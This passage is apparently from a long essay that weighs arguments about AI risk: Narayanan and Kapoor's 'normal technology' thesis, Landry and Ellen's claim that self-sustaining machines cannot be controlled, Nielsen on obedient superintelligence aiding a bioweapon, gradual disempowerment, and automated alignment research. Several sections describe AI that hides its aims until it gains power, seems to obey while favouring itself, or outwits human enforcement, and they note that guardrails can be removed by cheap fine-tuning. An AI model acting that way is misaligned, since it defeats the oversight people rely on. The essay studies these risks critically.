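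The surveillance Bostrom describes would constrain people without telling them how to live, so Hayek's argument barely applies to it, but Scott's does. Freedom tags would make everybody visible to officials, and the world authority would have the power to act on what it saw. Those are two of Scott's four conditions, and constant observation might soon produce a third, a weak public.

Bostrom's published point that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe can serve as an answer to Popper. But a redesign of civilisation could also contain a fatal mistake, and its designers couldn't learn from that either. A reasonable compromise is to ban the few experiments that could kill everyone and use Popper's method on everything else, including the institutions that enforce the ban.

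Landry and Schmachtenberger reply that they don't have a blueprint. Both prefer to spread decisions among the people with the relevant knowledge, and Landry explicitly wants something that fits local circumstances as well as if it had grown from below. His proposal to begin with small communities easily passes Popper's test, because a community that fails can go back to voting, and only its members will have been harmed. Schmachtenberger's complete new society is harder to classify. It would be small and voluntary, which Popper should approve of, but it would change property, work, law and education together, so nobody could tell which change had made it succeed or fail.

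Hayek's argument is more of a problem for them, because a society without private property would have no ordinary prices. In Schmachtenberger's story of the bridge and the owls, discussion replaces prices, and people learn from it that all the traffic is for one company. Discussion can find scattered knowledge this way, including knowledge that a price wouldn't have revealed, but it works here because there is only one company. A steel mill has thousands of possible customers, each with substitutes that only they know about, and they couldn't all be heard in any meeting.

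He also wants everyone to see the effects of everyone else's actions. This resembles the visibility that Scott feared, except that neighbours would be watching instead of officials. Defenders could say that this difference is decisive, because the disasters Scott described needed a powerful state. But they would still have to stop anyone from collecting what the neighbours saw.

### AI as a normal technology

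The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI requires neither a redesign of society nor drastic government intervention. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it.

Their argument depends on distinguishing between inventing AI methods, making useful products, and changing how people work, which happens slowly. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity had hardly raised productivity, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, which is Hayek's point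 again, so an AI system can't simply read it.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

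Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute Schmachtenberger's claim that reform cannot get societies out of multipolar traps. Steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and early airlines all competed by neglecting safety, and regulators ended those races by making the companies bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission because rivalry between armed states is the trap that regulators have least power to end.

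They would make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and carry on, rather than restrict who can have powerful AI. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they recommend better mail filters and browser warnings, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a fraudster or a salesman. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is no record of similar events to base them on, and they think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

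Suppose restricting access to a model stops 95 per cent of attacks, while three independent defences stop 70 per cent each. Together the three stop 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3 per cent. If somebody leaks the restricted model, the restriction stops nothing, but if one of the three defences fails, the other two still stop 91 per cent. These figures assume that the defences are independent, but an attacker clever enough to beat one may be able to beat them all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their measures, such as releasing models openly, would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They still recommend these measures, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

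They have since defended the thesis against its supporters as well as its critics. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that readers who came to accept the thesis after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing may have misunderstood it, since the argument about diffusion doesn't depend on models being weak.

The journalist Derek Thompson challenged it further in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary regulation. The reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and the case for resilience depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers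 do.

They think defenders usually can. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although anybody could download them, they mainly strengthened defence. They grant that there was a painful period when teenagers could bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids now face a real risk. But they doubt that restrictions would gain much time. Nuclear treaties could control enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

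### How the forecasts have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast looked accurate in the spring of 2026. They report that Thompson accepted it because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. These figures can't rule out a sudden change later, because even a technology that is about to spread quickly has little effect beforehand. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth than their opponents about the labour market of 2035. But it argues that they ask the wrong question, since AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

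Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting claim is easy to check once the results are known, but the persuasion claim is much harder to test. They discount a study in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. But researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm, so there may never be good enough evidence to prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

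They expect ordinary trials to catch dangerous systems early. If somebody sends a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its makers will withdraw it long before anyone trusts it with a factory. This works for a system that is merely stupid, but a deceptive one might behave well until it had more power. They conceded in 2025 that leading models had already shown some deception, but they treat this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help solve it, partly because developers can examine a system's internals. Their examples from older industries can't show whether detection will keep up, because machines such as steamboats couldn't change their behaviour when inspected.

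Their policy views have shifted a little. In 2025 they told governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, and they counted export controls as one such limit. By May 2026 they were calling American controls on chip exports a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree, and they accepted that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They still oppose licences for powerful models and fear that each restriction will lead to a stricter one. They also worry that government control is growing, and cite the designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

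Defenders of civilisation design can find their best reply in the 2026 essay itself, where Narayanan and Kapoor ask why governments haven't already invested in resilience if it is so useful. They answer that resilience needs many agencies to pass laws, spend money and share information, and that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have left the American government bad at all three. Schmachtenberger could say that this is his diagnosis in milder language. Narayanan and Kapoor want to repair ordinary policymaking, and he would reply, as he did to Rutt, that the companies with most to lose will pay to prevent that.

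## Landry's argument that general AI cannot be kept safe

Landry thinks that no trial, regulation or design can make general AI safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect trials and regulation to catch dangerous AI systems, as they eventually caught dangerous steamboats and aircraft. Landry uses "general AI" to mean a system that can handle any kind of task. He considers narrow AI useful, such as a system that only answers medical questions. He thinks general AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if the goals of its first version exactly matched humanity's.

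Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen argue that general AI cannot be kept safe because of what they call substrate-needs convergence. They claim that self-sustaining machines would, over time, change the environment towards conditions that machines need and humans cannot survive. A substrate is the material something is made of, mostly silicon and metal for machines and carbon-based cells for people.

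### How the argument works

Landry explained the idea to a podcast audience in March 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets it out in nine steps, which reduce to six:

1. Machines that maintain and reproduce themselves without people need different conditions from the ones people need.
2. Their parts keep changing as they learn, repair themselves and connect in new ways, and nobody, including the machines, can foresee all the results.
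3. Some changed parts affect the world in ways that help those parts last or multiply, so they become more common.
4. The machines have too many effects on the world for any control system to detect and correct.
5. So the machines gradually turn their surroundings into what their parts need, whatever goals they started with.
6. Humans cannot survive in those surroundings.

The argument applies only to machines that can keep running without people. Ellen defines general AI as machinery that learns and that can operate, repair and replace all its own parts. This definition includes a fully automated economy, even if nobody had set out to build a superintelligence, but excludes any chatbot that depends on human engineers and chip workers, however capable it is.

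Most researchers who worry about AI fear that a system will have the wrong goal. Many also expect instrumental convergence, in which a system with almost any goal tries to survive and gather resources because both help it reach that goal. Landry's argument doesn't require the machines to be trying to do anything harmful. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers, which happened without any dinosaur planning to fly. Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths on their front legs that later turned out to be useful for gliding and then for flying.

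Ellen also doubts that intelligence protects a system from this process. A rat is far cleverer than the parasite *Toxoplasma*, but the parasite can make an infected rat approach the smell of cat urine instead of fleeing. If a cat then eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* therefore requires that a system that starts safe also stay safe, at any size and for as long as it exists. It adds this to the usual requirements for AI alignment, which are that developers find a reliable way to give an AI goals, choose acceptable goals, serve humanity and not just themselves, and stop reckless people from replacing the safe system with a dangerous one.

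### What Rice's theorem rules out

Landry uses Rice's theorem, a computer science result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, to support the claim that control must fail. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It states that no algorithm can take every possible program and always answer correctly whether it has the property.

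The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the property "never prints LAUNCH". For any program *P* and input *x*, we could write a new program that runs *P* on *x* with its output hidden, then prints LAUNCH if *P* stops. The new program has the property exactly when *P* runs for ever, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

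Landry compares a new AI system to a message from aliens that people would have to read to find out whether it was harmful. In a second conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, he concluded that nobody can establish, in the general case, that an AI system will be even 10 per cent aligned for even ten minutes.

That is true of a universal checker, but engineers don't need one. They need to check the program they have built, and they can design it to make checking easy. Consider a program that controls a heater:

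1. Read the temperature.
2. Calculate a power level *u* by any method.
3. If *u* is below 0, change it to 0. If *u* is above 5, change it to 5.
4. Send *u* to the heater.

Anyone can prove that this program never sends a number outside the range from 0 to 5, because every number passes through the third line. The proof holds even if the second line uses a neural network that nobody understands. Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, so a checker could in principle go through every state, although 300 bits already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

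The theorem also doesn't rule out learning what a program does in its first ten minutes, since anyone can run it for that long. Landry replies that running it already means taking the risk. That is a serious problem if the system has access to the outside world. It is less serious if the system runs on an isolated computer, though a test there can't show how the world would respond.

The proof about the heater covers only the number that the program sends, but the room's temperature also depends on the wiring and the weather. To prove that a general AI was safe, somebody would have to define "safe for humanity" and then model the world well enough to show that the AI's outputs would never violate the definition. This difficulty supports Landry's case better than Rice's theorem does, and he makes a version of this argument. He says people would have to know the system's inputs, model its workings,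 predict its outputs, judge whether those outputs are safe and block the ones that aren't, and he claims they can do none of these. But his reasons mostly show that people can't always do these things perfectly, and the same is true of engineers who build bridges.

Landry gave bridges as an example of something engineers can make safe to a required standard. Rutt replied that nobody can guarantee a bridge against every earthquake, so engineers make collapse unlikely enough to accept, and he thought they should treat AI the same way. Landry answered that engineers can predict the forces on a bridge fairly well but have no approximation at all for AI. Rutt then suggested sending a language model a million test questions, which does give an approximation. If a million randomly chosen questions produce no dangerous answer, the failure rate on questions of that kind is very probably below three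 in a million.

Landry reasonably replied that people publish a model's answers online, where they become training material for the next model. The system and the questions therefore both change, and the old estimate no longer applies. This is a reason to keep testing and to distrust forecasts for the next century, but it doesn't mean that we learn nothing from testing.

### Whether correction can keep up with selection

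Ellen and several of his readers agree that the argument depends mainly on the fourth step, that no control system can keep up. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* explains this step with two physical systems. The molecules of a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so physicists can predict the pressure. The movements of three bodies orbiting one another don't average out, and a tiny measurement error grows until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee the results of its actions.

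But people can often control things they can't predict far ahead. Suppose an error of 1 millimetre doubles every hour. If nobody intervenes, it will exceed a kilometre after 20 hours. If somebody measures it every hour and brings it back to within 1 millimetre, it never exceeds 2 millimetres.

Correction can beat selection in the same way. Suppose a changed part multiplies 10 per cent faster than ordinary parts in each generation, and inspectors remove a fraction *c* of the changed parts each time. While changed parts are rare, their share changes by a factor of about 1.1 × (1 − *c*) per generation, so even fairly poor inspectors can shrink it, as long as they catch more than about 9 per cent of the changed parts.

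But they might not recognise every kind of change. If they never caught a type of part with the same 10 per cent advantage, it could grow from one in a million to half of the population in about 145 generations, or 12 years if the machines replaced their parts monthly. Selection would also favour parts that happened to be hard to catch.

Ellen argues that some effects will always escape control. A control system can act only on effects that it can sense, model and influence, while selection acts on every effect that helps a part survive, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He doesn't think more monitoring would help, because monitors are also machinery and have their own side effects.

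This shows that no control system can track everything, but it may not have to. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. To kill everybody, the machines would have to change something important, such as the temperature, the oxygen supply or the level of poison in food, and a control system could monitor those without identifying which part caused the change. But Landry told Rutt that nobody can know in advance which quantities matter. When manufacturers adopted CFCs, nobody knew to monitor the ozone layer, though scientists eventually discovered the damage.

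Commenters have challenged Ellen about other kinds of correction. One pointed out that failures in semiconductor factories don't build up until everyone inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice them. Ellen replied that such a factory depends on workers and a large human economy, so it couldn't stay open if it harmed people too much. Self-sufficient machines wouldn't have that constraint. This reply is strong because it explains why experience with ordinary industry may be misleading, but it doesn't show that deliberate correction would fail as well.

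Another commenter suggested using many redundant safeguards, so that a dangerous change would get through only if all of them missed it. If ten independent safeguards each missed one dangerous change in a hundred, all ten would miss the same change only once in 10²⁰ cases. Ellen answered that redundancy works for aircraft software because conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what counts as an error. A learning system is supposed to change, so its original safeguards may not detect a new kind of fault. A check that detects a corrupted file won't detect that a neural network has learned the wrong thing. He is right about this, but such checks could still protect a short list of safety limits from corruption for a very long time, more reliably than living things can copy anything.

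A third objection was that an aligned AI would notice the danger and choose another policy, if necessary by shutting down every AI, including itself. Ellen replied that this assumes the control he says is impossible, and that anyone who claims such a system would be safe has to prove it. It is reasonable to demand that proof from a developer. But Landry claims that misalignment is guaranteed, and his opponents' failure to prove the opposite doesn't establish that.

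When a reader asked for the proof of the fourth step, Ellen answered that people first had to understand the overall structure of the argument. One critic complained that Landry's work rests on a 517-page book of metaphysics that uses words such as "proof" and "theorem" in unusual senses. Ellen has since preferred the term "formal reasoning".

Landry has also worked with Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model that addresses the problem more directly. They consider every sequence of outputs that the machinery could produce, and ask how thoroughly the lethal sequences are mixed with the harmless ones. If the lethal ones form a few recognisable clusters, a simple control system can avoid them. If they are scattered so that one small change turns a harmless sequence into a lethal one, only a system about as complex as the machinery could tell them apart. Landry's argument requires the lethal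 sequences to be scattered like this, and Rice's theorem can't show that they are.

### Whether machines need a world that kills people

Landry's evidence that machines and people have incompatible needs comes mostly from manufacturing. Living cells use a few common elements at roughly room temperature, while making machine parts takes temperatures well above 500°C, and often 1,500°C. Most computers also work best in colder and drier places than people like.

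But a furnace only needs to be hot on the inside, and people already live near steelworks. Ellen adds that computer hardware can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than the human body. This would give machines less reason to protect a mild climate, but no reason to destroy one. The argument is more convincing when applied to side effects, because machines that kept multiplying would need more land, metal and energy, and they wouldn't be harmed if their waste poisoned crops.

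Rutt doubted they would need so much land. He guessed that all the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and all its data centres into 1,000, and said that farming had done far more damage. Landry replied that pollution doesn't stay near the factory. He also said that if energy use kept growing as it has for the past thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in under 400 years.

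That figure is too pessimistic. For the Earth to give off as much heat per square metre as the Sun's surface, energy use would have to rise to about 1.6 billion times today's level of roughly 20 terawatts. Getting there in 400 years would require growth of 5.4 per cent every year. At 2 per cent a year, it would take more than a thousand years. As Rutt said, such growth would stop long before then. A general AI running on computers that work better in the cold would also have its own reasons to limit it.

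Machines could also live elsewhere in the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to agree to move to another island. Leaving takes a lot of resources, so the machines that stayed would multiply faster. Even a minority that stayed for a few decades could be fatal to people.

The commenter who suggested redundant safeguards had earlier argued that an intelligent species can go for a very long time without taking something that would benefit it, since Hindus in India could eat cows but mostly don't. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is brief in evolutionary terms, and that nearly every machine would have to hold back, whereas some people in India do slaughter cows. But 4,000 years is much longer than the 500 years within which Landry expects the machines to destroy the ecosystem. Ellen could defend the point about age by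 counting generations, since 4,000 years is about 160 human generations, while parts that machines replaced every month would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years. His point that nearly every machine would have to hold back assumes that the restrained machines couldn't police the others.

The same commenter suggested that machines and living things might come to depend on each other, as different species have. Ellen asked what people could offer machines that did every job better. People might have nothing to offer. Their survival would then depend on machines continuing to value them, which again raises the question of whether correction can preserve those values.

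The history of life contains a precedent for Landry's general picture. More than two billion years ago, microbes began to release oxygen as waste, which was poisonous to much of the life around them. They transformed the whole atmosphere without pursuing any goal. But organisms that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. So the precedent supports the claim that a new form of life can ruin the world for an older one, but not the claim that it must kill everything.

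### Centuries or decades

Landry told Rutt that the harm might not appear for decades but would appear over hundreds of years. He thinks pollution would very probably be bad enough within a thousand years to disable all cellular life. Ellen describes the relevant period as decades to centuries, and reports Landry's estimate of under 500 years for extinction across the ecosystem.

Ellen argues that this could happen so much faster than ordinary evolution because machines would start with working software and factories, copy code almost exactly, and replace their parts in days or months. These are good reasons to expect fast change, but the number 500 doesn't follow from them.

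The date matters because Ellen also claims that extinction becomes certain "over sufficient time". An event with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year is also certain over sufficient time, but its chance over the next 500 years is only about one in two million. A reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suggested that the argument might need infinite time, and the reply was that it doesn't. Supporting that reply requires an estimate of how fast dangerous parts would appear and spread after correction, which the summary doesn't include.

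If the process takes centuries, other dangers from AI will probably arrive first, such as governments using it to control their populations. But people would have to act on Landry's warning long before the process killed anyone, because they could easily stop the machines only while the machines still needed them. That period might end within decades.

### A society that can refrain

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from general AI is not to build it. Ellen thinks this conclusion holds even if extinction isn't certain, because nobody can guarantee that the chance of it stays below an acceptable limit. The lack of an absolute guarantee can't be enough to justify a ban, since nobody can give one for biotechnology either. But it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence when more lives are at stake, as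 aviation regulators do, and for general AI that evidence doesn't exist.

Landry's argument also limits what civilisation design could achieve. Rutt imagined a society that owned its machines in common, told them each month what people wanted, and watched them closely enough to intervene. Landry answered that a machine could seem to follow instructions while increasingly favouring itself, and that whoever watched the machines would gain power over everybody else. Over time, he expects both rulers and citizens to lose their influence to the machines. If he is right, no form of ownership makes general AI safe, and a society has to be able to choose not to build it.

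Whether rivals could agree to that is a separate problem. Landry's answer is to teach communities, slowly, to choose wisely, which he sees as the way to keep technology serving people and nature. He still favours some ambitious engineering, such as raising mountains in the North African desert to bring back the rain. Rutt agreed with the direction but doubted that the work would be anywhere near finished by 2027 or 2028. He compared people to 12-year-olds who have found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic, and wondered whether humanity should just stop until it grows up.

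Such a society would have to watch industry as well as its AI laboratories. By Ellen's definition, companies could create general AI gradually by automating mines, chip factories, power stations and repair crews, and no single step would look like building it. To prevent this, the society could require some essential stage, such as making chips, to always depend on human workers. That would be expensive, since machines might do the work better. But it would preserve the check that Ellen says keeps today's factories from killing too many people, and people could support it without accepting that the whole argument is proved.

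## Whether aligned AI systems would be enough

Suppose Landry is wrong, and developers learn to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them. Safety researchers disagree about how much danger would remain. Some think alignment would remove most of it, or at least has to come first. Others think such systems could still lead to catastrophe in a badly organised society, and a few believe that alignment research is making catastrophe more likely.

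### An obedient machine with a dangerous user

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist asking an artificial superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, to design a virus. The virus must spread like measles, kill like Ebola and pass between people who have no symptoms. The system helps, and it is perfectly aligned if alignment means doing what the user wants.

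Designers could train an AI system to refuse dangerous requests, as they already do with chatbots, but Nielsen doubts that such guardrails would hold everywhere. Armed forces are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge, and some open-source developers object to withholding any. Guardrails can also be cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an open model far more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen also expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding nature is a single clear target, whereas people have to agree on guardrails and keep revising them.

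How much this matters depends on what has limited attackers so far. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. According to a historian Nielsen quotes, police found enough of its nerve gas to kill over four million people, yet its attacks killed dozens. The group's incompetence seems to have prevented many more deaths, and Nielsen fears that AI will give future attackers the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

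But even with a design for a virus, the cultist still has to obtain the DNA, grow the virus and release it, and screening or the police might stop him at any of these stages. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical response, and expects it to hold in the short term. He worries that AI will improve faster than the institutions that have to stop such attacks. He sees safety as a property of a system in particular surroundings, and compares it to fire safety, which nobody could achieve just by designing a safer match.

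He also claims that much alignment research does harm. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. That success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen therefore regards most alignment work as "market-supplied safety", which companies will pay for anyway because it makes their products easier to sell. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have increased the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

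The example shows that an alignment method can speed up commercial development, but not how much later the race would have started without it. Nielsen's own account of markets also limits his conclusion. Companies have a reason to fix a rude chatbot because customers soon notice it, but customers may not notice a system that hides its aims until it has more power. Research on detecting hidden aims would therefore be part of the undersupplied work he recommends.

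### One person or many

The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, provide a way of describing what alignment leaves out. They treat AI safety as a problem of delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines, and sort most of their 29 research directions by the number of people and AI systems. The ten fishing boats can illustrate all four combinations:

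| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | An owner's autopilot fishes where he tells it to | One owner's ten autopilots have to work together |
| **Several people** | Ten owners share a system that sets their quotas | Ten owners each send out their own autopilot |

Alignment usually means getting one AI system to do what one person or group wants, which Critch and Krueger call single/single delegation. A complete solution to that problem would still not stop ten autopilots, each following its own boat owner's instructions, from emptying the bay of fish. This is a multi/multi problem because it involves several AI systems acting for several people.

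Where several people rely on one system, Critch and Krueger suggest studying how they could share control over whether it runs. For many people with many systems, they suggest looking for "human-compatible equilibria". An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. Ten boats fishing every day until no fish are left is an equilibrium. So is four boats fishing under a quota that preserves the stock, if the fine for cheating is large enough.

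They also list social conditions that could make AI more dangerous, including unsafe development races, machines displacing people from the economy, and people losing abilities because machines do so much for them. However, they don't claim that any catastrophe is likely, and don't rank their research directions. Their scheme shows that single/single alignment is only part of the problem, but not how much of the danger lies in the rest.

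### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation they depend on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, and that it could plausibly end in extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so a government or company that treats them too badly weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

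In the economy, companies make what people want because people earn money by working and spend it on those things. Pay makes up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Once AI can do a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Employers and students then stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes people even easier to replace. As wages shrink, a smaller share of production responds to what people want.

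People might still be comfortable for a while. Suppose output grows twentyfold while consumers' share of spending falls from 70 per cent to 5 per cent. Consumers could then buy about 1.4 times as much as before (20 × 5/70). Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have more goods but less say in what the economy does. The supply of land wouldn't grow twentyfold, though, and the supply of energy might not either. If machines could use both more profitably, people with only 5 per cent of spending might be unable to afford food, which would be absolute disempowerment.

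Culture has also depended on people to hold and spread its ideas. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs can become. AI systems could create, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, so an ideology might flourish even after destroying its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training material, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that machines can preserve a pattern that nobody designed, but because people made Sydney famous, it doesn't show that such patterns can spread without people.

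States have needed people most of all. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Suppose citizens' taxes provide 80 per cent of a government's revenue. A general strike that halved citizens' earnings would cost the government 40 per cent of that revenue. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and citizens provided only 5 per cent, the same strike would cost the government 2.5 per cent, and ministers could ignore it.

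Better alignment could make this part worse. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to fire on a crowd, but a military robot perfectly aligned with its commander would obey them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because fixing a problem in one can move it to another. If wages collapse, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and the companies could spend their new wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

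The best evidence for the argument about states comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments are often less responsive to their citizens. But Norway built its democratic institutions before it found oil, and it has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from it. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a state depends somewhat less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people at all.

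*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People who noticed the loss early could use their remaining influence to slow the technology. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, but they describe what amounts to a multipolar trap, in which each company and country gains by replacing people. That explains how disempowerment could happen but does not establish that it will. They quote Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction, but this is a personal judgement.

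### "Alignment to what?"

Jonah Wilberg connects this debate to Schmachtenberger in an essay on the metacrisis as a framework for AI governance. He grants that people who work on AI policy are already familiar with much of Schmachtenberger's theory, such as its account of dangerous races. But he thinks they could learn from it that civilisation itself is a misaligned system, whose patterns of competition and growth conflict with what people value.

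If so, aligning AI with the present order would be a mistake. In *Metacrisis and AI governance*, the slides for a talk, Wilberg (2025) asks "Alignment to what?" An AI that obeys one person helps with whatever that person wants, good or bad. An AI that follows current norms and institutions inherits their faults, and would help a society that was destroying its own soil do so more efficiently. Wilberg wants AI aligned instead with people's "real values" and with the living world.

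He also thinks AI governance has concentrated on preventing uncoordinated collapse, one of Schmachtenberger's two bad futures, through treaties, industry standards and tests of new models. He would give equal attention to preventing the other, authoritarian control, for instance by copying Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy or by giving the whole population good AI advisers. This is a useful correction, because a government with exclusive use of a perfectly obedient superintelligence could become a permanent tyranny even though it had solved the alignment problem.

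In a forum discussion of *Metacrisis and AI governance*, one participant objected that the word "misaligned" presupposes some measure of proper alignment, and asked whether any civilisation in history had been properly aligned. Wilberg replied that he too had doubts about the word "civilisation" and had changed it to "global system" in the written version. The change clarifies what is supposed to be misaligned, but it doesn't provide a measure of proper alignment.

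Kulveit and colleagues have an easier task than Wilberg. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and they need only show that AI would reduce it. Wilberg's "real values" require somebody to decide which of people's wants are real, so Cremer and Kemp's question about who decides applies fully to him.

### The case for alignment first

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, gives the most direct reply to these arguments. According to Nielsen's postscript, Byrnes considers a future in which a single superintelligence comes to dominate the world, whether or not anybody wanted that. Its goals would then determine what happened to everyone, so alignment would be the right aim after all.

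The same reasoning applies to several machines, if they are powerful enough. A fishing quota works only if the coastguard can catch the boats that break it. If the autopilots could outwit the coastguard and sink its ships, the quota would fail however wisely the owners had set it. Good institutions could help against such misaligned machines only by stopping people from building them. Nielsen answers that alignment is still a subsidiary goal, and that the market already supplies it well. He also admits that the issue is complicated, because he thinks alignment work has probably brought a single dominant superintelligence closer in time while making it less likely to happen at all.

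Another reason to start with alignment is that social change can be slow. The world took a century to get rid of leaded petrol, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. If superintelligence is ten years away, an engineer might finish a new training method in time, but someone reforming democracy almost certainly wouldn't finish. However, this argument compares the fastest kind of technical work with the slowest kind of social change. A law requiring companies to screen DNA orders could pass through parliament sooner than researchers are likely to solve alignment.

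Aligned AI might also help prevent other catastrophes. Critch and Krueger themselves list this among the reasons to care about AI safety, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about misaligned superintelligence. Safe and powerful systems could automate many of the necessary precautions. They could also forecast, negotiate and check agreements, as supporters of AI coordination tools hope. Developers might train them to refuse to invent anything that human institutions could not yet handle.

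Aligned AI systems may not be enough, because each would be aligned with a particular person or group. An AI adviser working for one fishing-boat owner would look for the quota that suited him best, or help him ruin the other owners if he preferred that. Similarly, training AI systems to refuse to invent dangerous things would protect the world only if every leading developer did so.

### Machines that do alignment research

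Several people who put alignment first hope to have AI do most of the alignment work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people to align the next and check that it is safe. The paper mentions similar proposals by Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Josh Clymer. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the approach is attractive because AI models already help to build their successors, so alignment research needs a comparable boost to keep up.

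*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a test of one part of the idea. It covers ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

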